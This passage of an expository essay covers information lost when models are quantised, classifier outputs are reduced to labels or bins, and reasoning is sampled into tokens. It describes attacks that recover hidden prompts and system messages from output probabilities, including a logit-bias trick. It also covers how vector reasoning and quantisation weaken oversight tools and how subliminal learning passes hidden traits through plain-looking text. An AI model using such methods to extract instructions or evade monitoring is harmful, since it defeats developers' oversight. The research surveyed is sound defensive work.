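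An answer may also stay the same while the evidence behind it weakens. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, found that 4-bit quantisation changed only 265 of a vision-language model's 9,000 answers and barely affected its accuracy. But it could shift the underlying yes-or-no scores toward those the model gives when average image tokens replace the real ones. This suggests the model was using the picture less, even when its answer didn't change.

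Some instability is just a consequence of lower accuracy. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) tested how often small models changed their answers when multiple-choice options were reordered. Quantised models did this more often, but no more than expected if enough of the original models' answers were replaced with random guesses to match the lost accuracy. At 4 bits, however, a model with 0.6 billion weights favoured certain answer positions far more strongly than this replacement would predict.

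### Caches, search vectors and image tokens

As a language model writes, it keeps a cache of two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token at each attention layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cache holds 65,536 numbers per token, or about 13 gigabytes for a 100,000-token prompt at 16 bits per number. Zandieh and colleagues report no loss of quality when they compressed such a cache to 3.5 bits per number, and a marginal loss at 2.5 bits. At 3.5 bits, the 13 gigabytes would shrink to about 3. As with quantised weights, an unchanged average score doesn't guarantee that every answer stayed the same.

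Search engines can also quantise their stored text embeddings, even to 1 bit per entry. A vector with 1,024 entries then takes 128 bytes instead of 2,048. For two such vectors of length 1, with only the stored one quantised, the error formulas of Zandieh and colleagues give a typical dot-product error of about 0.04 at 1 bit and 0.007 at 4 bits. An error of 0.04 hardly matters if the right document scores 0.8 and the others score 0.5. But in the earlier calculation for the LIMIT data set, the right profile scored about 0.14 and the best wrong one about 0.13, so the typical 1-bit error would be much larger than the difference. A search engine can reduce the risk of missing the right document by using the 1-bit vectors to find a few hundred candidates and then ranking those with more precise vectors.

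Some image models use a vector codebook to turn a picture into discrete tokens, which a language model can predict the way it predicts words. With 8,192 codebook entries, each patch of the picture becomes a 13-bit index, and a picture of 256 patches takes 416 bytes. Two patches that differ only in a small printed digit may receive the same index. A continuous image token keeps the patch's vector instead, so it can preserve such differences if the encoder captured them.

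More training can't restore a distinction that the codebook has erased. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (Han, Saria and colleagues, 2026) represents this as a minimum loss that rises with the share of relevant information removed and doesn't fall with more data. The principle follows from the data processing inequality, but the paper's language experiments aren't a clean test of it, because quantisation also merged the tokens that the model had to predict, which made the task easier.

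### Do explanations still hold after quantisation?

Researchers often study a model at full precision, while users run a quantised version. To test whether findings carry over, Duan applied sparse autoencoders trained on two original models to the activations of versions with rounded weights. A feature "survived" if its activity across the same text had a correlation above 0.9 with its activity in the original model:

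| Bits per weight | Features surviving in Pythia-70M | Features surviving in Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% |

Most features became less accurate rather than disappearing. At 6 bits, none of Gemma's active features had a correlation below 0.5. Features with weak peak activity were the least likely to survive. In Gemma at 6 bits, 5% of the weakest quarter survived, compared with 92% of the strongest quarter.

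Duan also reports that 7-bit rounding improved Gemma's perplexity while damaging almost a fifth of its features. That comparison is doubtful, because the original model's perplexity was 46 by one method and 459 by another, whereas Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured 8.73. The evaluation may have run the model in an unusual way, which could also have affected the features. The results for Pythia-70M are more reliable and show a similar decline. Both sets of results come from simple rounding, and more careful methods might preserve more features.

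A low correlation doesn't prove that the information is lost, because rounding might have changed the direction that represents a feature. The old autoencoder would then read the feature badly, but a new one could still read it well. Either way, someone who wants to monitor a quantised model with an existing tool would need to test that tool on the quantised model and perhaps retrain the tool.

Explanations of image classifiers vary even more. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, rounded the weights of five networks trained on two-way choices such as pizza or steak. They compared heatmaps from LIME, a method that alters parts of an image to find out which ones affect the prediction. The table gives the average correlation with the original network's heatmaps:

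| Network | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

EfficientNet-B0 remained competitive in accuracy at 8 bits despite its low correlation. A second method, Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer to map the image regions that matter to a prediction, gave it a correlation of 0.67. Part of the apparent change therefore depends on the explanation method. LIME also alters the input at random, so some of the disagreement could be noise.

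In language models, quantisation can change which components matter for an answer. Wang and colleagues identified the 300 neurons that contributed most to recalling certain facts in the original models. After quantisation, fewer neurons contributed that much, with the clearest reductions in the last layers. The overall contributions of attention and feed-forward layers fell most in the final two layers of Qwen2.5-7B, while in Llama3-8B they fell in the middle-to-late layers and rose at the end. A list of important neurons from the original model may therefore be inaccurate for the quantised one.

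The explanations that language models write about their own answers seem to be less sensitive to quantisation. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) tested six models with three quantisation methods. The quality of the explanations fell by at most 4.4%, and their faithfulness, meaning how well they match the model's behaviour, fell by at most 3.9% on average. But a model can write an equally good explanation after its internal features have changed, so these results don't show that an analysis of the original model's activations still applies to the quantised model.

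## What is lost when a classifier's output becomes a label or a confidence bin?

Most people who use a classifier see only a label, perhaps with a confidence score. Reducing the output distribution to a label or a rounded score discards information that can matter for decisions and for training other models. It also makes the input harder to reconstruct, which is sometimes the aim.

### From probabilities to a decision

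Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of skin into ten categories and produces these probabilities for two patients:

| | Ordinary mole | Melanoma | Eight other conditions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Patient B | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Both patients get the top label "ordinary mole". A label chosen from ten can carry at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, and it usually carries less. If 90% of photographs get the label "ordinary mole" and the other nine labels share the rest equally, the label carries only 0.79 bits on average.

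A doctor must decide whether to take a biopsy. Suppose missing a melanoma is nine times as bad as taking an unnecessary biopsy. If the probability of melanoma is p, the expected harm is 9p without a biopsy and 1 − p with one, so a biopsy is the better choice when p is above 0.1. By this rule, patient B should have a biopsy and patient A should not, but both have the same label.

The decision carries at most 1 bit, but a clinic that stores only labels can't recover it, because the label and the decision keep different parts of the original probabilities. Storing the decision preserves it, but only for one threshold. If a safer kind of biopsy lowered the threshold to 0.01, patient A would need one too, and the clinic couldn't tell that from the stored "no".

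### What the discarded probabilities can teach

The probabilities that a label leaves out are also useful for training. In knowledge distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean made the method widely known in 2015 and showed that training a student on the teacher's full probabilities (soft labels) can work better than training it on labels alone (hard labels).

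*Multimodal Emergency Vehicle Classification via Audio-Visual Transformers and Knowledge Distillation* (2026) illustrates this with a recording of a police car. The hard label assigns probability 1 to "police car" and 0 to everything else. A teacher model might assign 0.72 to police car, 0.15 to ambulance, 0.07 to fire engine and 0.06 to road noise. A student model can learn from these numbers that a police siren sounds more like an ambulance than like road noise. The paper also describes a moderate similarity to fire engines, but the 0.07 for fire engine is hardly different from the 0.06 for road noise.

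Developers often enlarge the small probabilities during training by dividing the logits by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. At T = 2, the four probabilities above become 0.49, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.14. Anyone who knows T can reverse this step, so it loses no information, but it gives the less likely answers more influence on the student.

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that replacing soft labels with hard ones consistently reduced the benefit of distillation for image classifiers, especially when training data was scarce. But soft labels take more space. With 1,000 classes, a hard label takes 10 bits, while a soft label with 16 bits per entry takes 16,000. *A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* (2026) reports that saving space by giving all images with the same hard label the same average soft label worked no better than using hard labels. This suggests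 that much of the benefit comes from differences between images of the same class.

In a language model, the soft label is the teacher's whole next-token distribution, and the hard label can be a single token drawn from it. Wang, Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, compared the two and also tried mixing them. The table gives average scores on four reasoning benchmarks:

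| Training labels | Llama, 8 billion weights to 1 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion to 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 16.4 | 52.5 |
| Soft | 23.3 | 51.9 |
| Fixed mixture | 24.2 | 53.6 |
| Mixture with an added penalty for risky tokens | 26.3 | 55.2 |

By the data processing inequality, hard labels can't contain anything about the teacher that the soft labels lack, so the benefit of adding them comes from how a small student learns. With unlimited data and the usual loss function, the two kinds of label give the student the same target. Wang and colleagues found that students trained on the mixture matched the teacher less closely on text the teacher had written, but stayed closer to it when continuing their own text, where one mistake can lead to others. The proposed explanation is that hard labels help where only one token is right, such as a plus sign in a calculation, and soft labels help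 where several would be acceptable.

### Calibration and grouping loss

A confidence score keeps more information than a label but less than the full distribution. Users generally want the score to be calibrated, meaning it matches how often the classifier is right. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives the example of ten cases with a confidence of 0.7, of which a calibrated classifier gets seven right.

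A calibrated score only has to be right on average. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.8 to equal numbers of two kinds of case, whose true probabilities of being positive are 0.95 and 0.65. Overall, 80% of these cases are positive, so the score is calibrated, but it is off by 0.15 for every case. Grouping loss measures this kind of error.

To define it, let Y be 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one, and let S be the score. Q is the true probability given everything in the input, and C is the average of Q over all cases with the same score. The error S − Y is the sum of three differences, (S − C) + (C − Q) + (Q − Y). When we square this sum and average it, the cross terms vanish, because C − Q averages to zero among cases with the same score and Q − Y averages to zero among cases with the same input. This leaves

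E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The first term is the calibration loss, the second is the grouping loss, and the third is irreducible noise, which would remain even if the classifier output the true probability for every input. In the example, the calibration loss is 0 and the grouping loss is 0.15² = 0.0225. The noise is the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.65 × 0.35, which is 0.1375, and the total is 0.16. Some papers add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles all these figures.

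If the classifier had given the same cases a score of 0.9, it would also have a calibration loss of 0.01. Recalibration, which replaces each score with the observed rate, would change the 0.9 to 0.8 and remove that loss. But it could not reduce the grouping loss, because both kinds of case have the same score and any function of the score will treat them alike.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) connects this to information theory. If we measure error by log loss instead of squared error, the grouping loss is I(Y;X|S), the information about the outcome Y that the input X contains but the score S does not. In the example, it is 0.11 bits per case. It is zero exactly when the score is sufficient for predicting the outcome. In an extreme case from the paper, half the inputs have a true probability of 0.9, the other half have 0.1, and the classifier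 gives every input a score of 0.5. This score is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling the cases apart.

The noise is irreducible only for a given input. Adding a blood test to the input might separate the cases at 0.65 into some at 0.9 and others at 0.4, which would make part of the noise avoidable.

### Estimating the grouping loss

Calibration is fairly easy to check, because it only requires counting outcomes among cases with similar scores. Grouping loss is harder to measure because it depends on the true probabilities, which nobody can observe when each input occurs only once. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) estimates a lower bound on it. The method takes the cases with a given score, divides them into regions with a decision tree, and compares how often the outcome is positive in each region. The variance between regions gives the lower bound,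 which leaves out any variation in the true probabilities within a region.

If the tree separated the two kinds of case in the example perfectly, it would find the whole 0.0225. If its two regions were mixed 80/20 and 20/80, their averages would be 0.89 and 0.71, and it would find only 0.0081. For neural networks, the tree uses the activations just before the output, so it can't find differences that the network has already removed.

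Chance can also make regions look different. If many regions each had 30 cases and a true rate of 0.8, random variation would produce an apparent grouping loss of about 0.005. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract an estimate of this effect, and they use half of the data to choose the regions and the other half to measure them.

### What confidence bins add

A second correction is for binning. To have enough cases to count, researchers usually put similar scores into the same bin, just as other researchers binned activations to estimate mutual information. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that this adds to the grouping loss. For squared error, the added loss is the average variance of the calibrated scores C within each bin:

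grouping loss after binning = grouping loss before + E[Var(C | bin)].

If calibrated scores are spread evenly across a bin of width w, this variance is w²/12, the same as the mean squared rounding error of a quantiser with step w. Ten equal bins between 0 and 1 add only 0.0008, but two equal bins, such as "likely" and "unlikely", add 0.021, almost as much as the grouping loss in the example.

Binning can also make a score look better calibrated than it is. Suppose one bin contains equal numbers of cases with scores of 0.7 and 0.9, whose observed rates are 0.75 and 0.85. The classifier is underconfident about the first group and overconfident about the second, but the average score and the average rate are both 0.8, so the errors cancel.

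Finer groups are not always better, however, because a classifier has to learn each group's probability from data. In an example from *Random Forest Calibration* (2025), a decision tree that puts every case in one group has no calibration loss and a grouping loss of 0.15. A tree with much smaller groups reduces the grouping loss to 0.12 but has a calibration loss of 0.29, because its predictions are based on too few training examples.

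### Grouping loss in real classifiers

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other unusual versions of ImageNet objects, most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration didn't remove it. After recalibration, ConvNeXt Tiny's average accuracy matched its confidence at each confidence level, but the network was strongly overconfident in one region of its activations and underconfident in the other. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, they found little or no grouping loss.

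BART, a language model, similarly showed grouping loss when it classified questions on five topics absent from its fine-tuning data, but not on the five topics it had learned. Both results suggest that grouping loss is worse on unfamiliar data. Since the method gives only a lower bound, it can't rule out grouping loss on familiar data.

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, applied the idea to text-generating models. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth years of about 5,000 people and scored its confidence by how consistent its answers were when they repeated the question. The scores matched the share of correct answers well overall and for American and French people, but they were badly wrong for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

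The estimated grouping loss on these questions was still only about 0.002, likely in part because grouping loss is an average, so errors concentrated in small groups add little to it. A low grouping loss is therefore weak evidence that a score is reliable for every group.

Chen and colleagues then recalibrated the scores separately in eight groups that a decision tree found. On questions about who composed a song, where Mistral-7B stated its confidence in words, ordinary recalibration removed nearly all the calibration loss but reduced the grouping loss only from 0.096 to 0.091. Separate recalibration reduced it to 0.009. These figures include both outcomes. The method did not help with open-ended questions, and the models tested were small and dated from 2023 and 2024.

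### When the hidden differences change a decision

Grouping loss doesn't always lead to worse decisions. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, show that the harm depends on how close the score is to the decision threshold. We can apply their analysis to the score of 0.8 that covers true probabilities of 0.95 and 0.65. The costs below are on a scale where a false alarm and a missed case together cost 1:

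| Act if the probability is at least | Decision at a score of 0.8 | Cases decided wrongly | Average extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Act | None | 0 |
| 0.7 | Act | Those at 0.65 | 0.025 |
| 0.8 | Act | Those at 0.65 | 0.075 |
| 0.9 | Don't act | Those at 0.95 | 0.025 |

At a threshold of 0.5, both kinds of case call for the same action, so hiding the difference does no harm. The harm is greatest when the threshold equals the score. At that point it always lies between the grouping loss and half the square root of the grouping loss. Here those limits are 0.0225 and 0.075, and this example reaches the upper one.

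Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested the theory on six pretrained models and 14 data sets for detecting hate speech. More advanced recalibration methods did no better than a simple one. Retraining the last layer, or training a new model on both the inputs and the old scores, improved decisions further. Their estimate of how much grouping loss worsens decisions explained about half the variation in these gains, while standard measures such as calibration error explained at most a tenth.

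### Recovering a prompt from output probabilities

If a provider returned full probabilities, users could choose their own thresholds and look for grouping loss. But the probabilities can also reveal the input. A language model is a classifier with one class for each token in its vocabulary, and its output distribution contains much more information about the prompt than the chosen token does.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used this to recover hidden prompts. Their method relies on a regularity in the output. The model's final hidden state h has D entries, and each token i has a vector wᵢ of the same length. The token's logit is the dot product wᵢ·h, and its probability is pᵢ = exp(wᵢ·h)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If we take logarithms and subtract the value for some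 reference token r, Z cancels out:

log pᵢ − log pᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ)·h.

Each of these differences is a weighted sum of the same D numbers. Suppose h has two entries, h₁ and h₂, and four tokens have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). With the first token as the reference, the differences are h₁, h₂ and h₁ + h₂, so anyone who has the first two can calculate the third. The possible outputs therefore lie in a two-dimensional subspace, although there are four probabilities.

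Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens and a hidden state with 4,096 entries. The log probabilities of 4,097 suitable tokens are therefore enough to calculate all the others, with no loss apart from rounding. In practice, Nazir and colleagues used about 100 extra tokens, chosen at random, because some token vectors are almost combinations of others. The compressed values are a linear transformation of the hidden state, which in exact arithmetic almost certainly differs for every prompt.

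This made it practical to give the distributions from many steps of a reply to a second model, the inverter. On requests for code sent to Llama 2 Chat, the inverter recovered 60% of the prompts exactly, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. With only the first step, it recovered 3%, so most of the improvement came from the later steps. Replies often repeat or paraphrase parts of the prompt, and some of those parts appear only later in the reply.

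The recovery rate was much lower, at 13%, for prompts from a set of conversations about helpful and harmful requests. Hidden system messages, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything, were also much harder to recover.

### What hiding the probabilities protects

The earlier method that recovered 17% used only text, but it also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the probabilities. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, provide a cleaner test. They searched for the input to a small model with 33 million weights, using the same algorithm but different amounts of output. The inputs were one to three random tokens, and the table gives the share recovered exactly:

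| Available for each output token | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Highest logit | 1.6% | 26.1% | 69.0% |
| Highest 5 logits | 19.5% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| Highest 100 logits | 91.8% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| All 50,257 logits | 99.9% | 98.0% | 94.1% |

Even a few logits per token help an attacker a lot. The decline in the last row must come from a harder search, not a loss of information, because a longer output includes everything in a shorter one. The attack requires the model's weights and works best on short inputs. It recovered no texts of 15 to 24 tokens exactly, but it did find 139 tokens of invented personal data, including parts of passwords.

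A text reply alone can still reveal much of its prompt's meaning, even when most of the exact wording is lost. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained an inverter to predict text backwards, from a single reply to the prompt that produced it. For a small Qwen model, the reconstructed prompts had a word-overlap score of 64%. When the same kind of inverter was given replies from Llama 2, the overlap was only 12%, but a standard measure of similarity in meaning was 84%, compared with 86% for Qwen.

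A provider that returns only text or labels therefore makes prompts harder, but not impossible, to recover. It also makes the system less useful, because an auditor who sees only labels can measure accuracy but not calibration, and a developer can't distil from soft labels. Users can partly get around this by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers, as in the birth-year experiment, but that takes many more queries.

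Partial restrictions can fail too. Some providers have returned the log probability of only the most likely token while letting users add a bias to any token's logit. Nazir and colleagues explain that an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model chooses it, and the bias needed reveals the token's log probability. Removing the bias option prevents this, but takes away a feature that some customers use.

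The risk also depends on who receives the output. Users learn nothing by recovering their own prompts, but they could use the same attack to recover a developer's system message, and a thief could use it on stored outputs. Soft labels can also expose a teacher's training data. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) reports that they can pass on facts the teacher memorized, even when the student's training examples don't include them.

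A provider can sometimes reduce these risks by returning only the number the user needs. For the skin classifier, returning only the probability of melanoma would let each doctor apply a suitable threshold and would reveal less about the photograph than returning all ten probabilities.

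## What is lost when a language model turns its state into a token?

A language model reduces its output to a single token at every step, then takes that token as its next input. This discards most of what the model's hidden state could hold, and some researchers have built models that skip this reduction. Whether doing so helps depends on how much of the discarded information the model needs and how easily it can rebuild that information from the text.

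### From state to token

Suppose a model has just written "The number is even" and its final hidden state gives high scores to only three tokens: 2.00 to "so", 1.31 to "and" and 1.31 to "but". The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The model draws one token at random, say "but", and looks up its embedding, which becomes the input at the next position. That embedding is the same vector whether "but" had a probability of 0.25 or 0.99.

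Almost all of the loss happens when the model samples a token. The softmax discards only a constant added to every score, and the probabilities of a few thousand tokens are enough to reconstruct the final state, which makes it possible to recover the prompt from the full probabilities.

### The 17-bit argument

A token chosen from a vocabulary of V tokens can carry at most log₂ V bits. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of methods that let AI agents exchange internal states, puts this limit at 15 to 17 bits for current models. A hidden state of 4,096 or more numbers can store over 40,000 bits, so Liu estimates that sampling compresses it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. According to the forecast *AI 2027*, as quoted in *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds 16.6 bits, about as much as one of the thousands of numbers in the state. The forecast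 proposes getting around this limit with "neuralese", in which a model passes its vectors back to itself instead of words.

*Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* (2025) states the argument as an inequality between log V and the differential entropy of the scores. But differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous variables, can be negative and changes with the scale of the scores, so it is not a count of bits.

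Real tokens also rarely come close to the 17-bit maximum. In the example, the draw has an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured this entropy for more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. It was below 0.01 for about half of the tokens and above 0.672 for only 20%. The paper doesn't give the unit, but 0.672 is less than 1 bit even if it is in natural-log units. The uncertain tokens were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", where the reasoning could change direction, while the predictable ones mostly completed words or formulas. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found a similar pattern in 45.9 million tokens from three other models, where the most predictable 60% contributed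 almost nothing to the total entropy.

A narrower channel might seem to make the bottleneck worse. But the 1.5 bits come from the random draw, and the state was already fixed before it. Anyone who has the weights and the preceding text can run the model again and get the same state, apart from small rounding differences between machines. In symbols,

H(state | text, weights) = 0,

however many bits the state could store. The text therefore hasn't lost the information in Shannon's sense, although recovering it takes computation.

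This depends on the model having no memory outside the text. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) considers generators that also keep a private, partly random state. It proves that the visible text is still enough to calculate the probabilities of what comes next, but the computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible private states. Ten private bits give 1,024 states, but 1,000 bits give more than 10³⁰⁰, too many for the calculation to be feasible in practice. For an ordinary language model, the calculation takes only one more pass over the text.

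A task can also require little information. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) calculates that an agent's memory needed at least 110 to 281 bits on its benchmark, which would fit in 7 to 17 tokens if every token were used to capacity. Language models need more tokens than that because they don't reliably read facts packed so tightly.

### What the model and its readers lose

In practice, a model doesn't rerun the whole text for every token, because each layer can read the keys and values it cached at earlier positions. The next step can therefore use far more than the last token. But the keys and values at a layer come from the output of the layer below, so information can't move from a high layer at one position to a low layer at the next.

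For example, suppose a model with 32 layers works out at layer 30 that a number is divisible by 7. At the next position, layers 31 and 32 can read that result from the cache, but the first 30 can't. If the model needs 10 more layers to build on the result, it has to write the result down or compute it again. The model loses results that it computes too late in the stack to carry forward. Writing out intermediate steps, known as chain-of-thought reasoning, gets around this limit because each written token enters at the first layer.

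People who read the text without the weights can't tell that "but" was one of three plausible options, or that the model assigned "so" twice the probability of "but". The words also may not describe the computation that produced them. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens serve as a state for the model's next computation and don't have to record the previous one. Different computations can lead to the same words, and the words only have to contain what the model needs to continue.

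### Feeding the state back

Coconut, a 2024 method, replaces some written reasoning steps with the model's own last hidden state. The model feeds this vector in as the next input embedding without choosing a word. Training starts with written reasoning and replaces it in stages with these "continuous thoughts". The Coconut paper suggests that one such vector could represent several possible next steps at once, letting the model explore them in parallel.

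In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) tested this on a logic task with two possible answers, designed to reward parallel exploration. When they removed the continuous thoughts from four fine-tuned models, accuracy fell by at most 1 percentage point. GPT-2's accuracy stayed at 99.0%, compared with 85.3% for a version that wrote out its reasoning. The final answer was already the leading candidate at the first thought, so the model had apparently learned a shortcut. But in small models trained from scratch on a simpler version of the task, removing the thoughts cut accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8% with 2 layers, and from 91.2% to 34.1% with 12.

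Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also studied Soft Thinking, a method that needs no extra training and feeds back an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. In QwQ-32B, these averages had almost the same effect as the single most likely token, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between the resulting states. One reason is that the distributions had an average entropy of only about 0.26 bits, so a single token dominated most of the averages. They also suggest that pretraining makes models settle on a single token.

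Training a model to produce such mixtures gave better results. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, trained a model with 1 billion weights on arithmetic word problems and compared several kinds of reasoning step:

| Reasoning steps | Average accuracy on four tests | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Written tokens | 53.8% | 56.5 |
| Coconut | 27.6% | 6.0 |
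| Their method with raw hidden states | 47.7% | 10.1 |
| Their method with mixtures of token embeddings | 55.8% | 10.3 |

A raw hidden state and a mixture have the same number of entries, so storage capacity can't explain the gap between the last two rows. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the large difference in form between raw final states and token embeddings, which the model's early layers learned to process. In the terms used earlier, the mixtures may have contained more usable information than the raw states.

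On harder problems, a model with 7 billion weights improved from 73.8% to 79.8% on MATH-500 while using about a quarter as many steps. Its gain on competition problems, from 17.7% to 19.2%, is within the margin of error. The tests also capped every chain at about 4,000 steps, which probably cut short many of the written solutions to the competition problems, since these averaged 4,016 tokens.

A better score doesn't prove that a model is using what its continuous thoughts contain. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight model to choose chess moves with four continuous thoughts, then applied reinforcement learning that gave the lowest score to illegal moves. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%, compared with 52% for a version that reasoned in words. It still picked the best move only about 10% of the time, which is roughly what choosing legal moves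 at random would achieve. Kshirsagar then interfered with the thoughts on 100 test positions, before and after reinforcement learning:

| What filled the four thought positions | Legal moves before | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| One fixed average vector | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of normal length | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44% | 57% |
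| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Vectors of zeros | 1% | 9% |

The 58% in the first row comes from a separate run of the model that scored 61%. Replacing the thoughts with a fixed vector or noise did no harm, so the model was not relying on anything in them specific to the board. Performance collapsed with zeros, probably because the model had never seen an input like that. A test on 1,000 positions confirmed this pattern for the final model and found that removing the thoughts caused a small but real drop in performance. The thought vectors were also nearly the same for every board, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. That similarity alone would be weak evidence, since small differences between vectors can matter a lot, but the replacement test removed those differences too.

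Kshirsagar concludes that training helped mainly by changing the weights. The experiment used one training run of one model in one domain, and results elsewhere differ. In Switch, a similar system for mathematics, replacing the continuous steps with random vectors lowered accuracy by 9.5 points, and replacing them with zeros lowered it from 100% to 33.3% on problems it had solved using those steps. Its developers took this as evidence that the steps contribute to solving the problems. According to Kshirsagar's review, *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that Coconut's thoughts act largely as placeholders, while an interpretability study of larger models found that those models' thoughts contain compressed reasoning steps.

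An earlier study reported that CODI, which also compresses written reasoning into vectors, alternates between storing and computing. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found the same alternation in control models that lacked CODI's feedback loop or training schedule. The evidence that mixtures of embeddings let a model follow several lines of reasoning at once has a similar weakness. Deng and colleagues measured how well the mixtures matched three or four alternative solutions, which shows that the mixtures represent the alternatives but not that the model uses them.

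### Passing states between agents

The bottleneck argument is stronger when the sender and the receiver are different agents. Suppose one agent has read a confidential 50-page file and sends another a two-line summary. The second agent doesn't have the file, so it can't recompute the first agent's state, and the information left out of the summary is lost to it. A longer message could include more of that information.

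Most of the 18 methods in Liu's survey send embeddings, hidden states, or cached keys and values. An embedding can be a probability-weighted average, as in Soft Thinking, while hidden states also contain intermediate results. With the cached keys and values, the receiver can continue as if it had read the sender's context itself. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cache takes up about 60,000 times as much space as the tokens it was computed from. A receiver with the same model could rebuild the cache from the text, so sending it saves computation but adds no information. Sending hidden states or caches can also expose the sender's prompt, since hidden states identify it.

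Agents also receive long outputs from tools such as search engines. In *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a compressor, Coca-Cola, to turn each search result into 128 vectors. The training rewarded it for keeping the agent's next action the same as it would have been with the full result. Across eight combinations of models and question sets, this cut the agents' token use by 70–89% and their running time by 24–56%. The agents also answered more questions correctly than with the uncompressed results in all eight cases. The table gives four of them:

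| Question set and agent | Full text | Text summary | Vectors trained to rebuild the text | Coca-Cola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 11.0% | 23.1% | 23.7% | 25.7% |
| 2Wiki, Qwen | 17.3% | 21.1% | 13.7% | 24.0% |
| HotpotQA, GLM | 20.5% | 13.5% | 16.5% | 23.5% |
| Natural Questions, GLM | 21.5% | 16.0% | 17.0% | 23.5% |

The compressor more likely helped by removing distractions than by adding information about the answer, which it could do only by supplying facts from its own training. In the first row, an ordinary text summary produced most of the same gain, so little of the improvement there came from using vectors. With the GLM agent, summaries did worse than the full text on three of the four question sets, while Coca-Cola did better on all four.

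Which information the compressor keeps also matters more than how exactly its vectors reproduce the original text. Vectors trained to rebuild the full text did worse in all four rows, even though they came from the same kind of compressor. Hiding the question and the agent's current reasoning from Coca-Cola reduced its score on Natural Questions from 23.5% to 18.3%, because it no longer had a basis for selecting the relevant details. Liu and colleagues begin with a capacity argument for using vectors, but add that the information available in practice depends on what the compressor can encode and the agent can use.

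### Readable words and unreadable vectors

Whatever the gains from continuous states, people cannot read vectors as they can read tokens. *13 arguments about a transition to neuralese AIs* points out that developers use written reasoning to debug models and detect misuse. Written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, but people can at least examine it without the tools they would need to interpret a vector. Liu's survey recommends continuous states for intermediate messages between closely linked agents, and text where people need to oversee the work.

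Tokens may also make a long chain of steps more reliable, because choosing a word removes small errors in the vector, much as a digital signal removes noise. Models that read words can also process a whole training text in parallel, whereas a model that feeds back its states has to compute them one after another.

### What sampled text can still transmit

Readable text can also carry information that its readers don't notice. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the responses that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on them. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it named owls more often than before.

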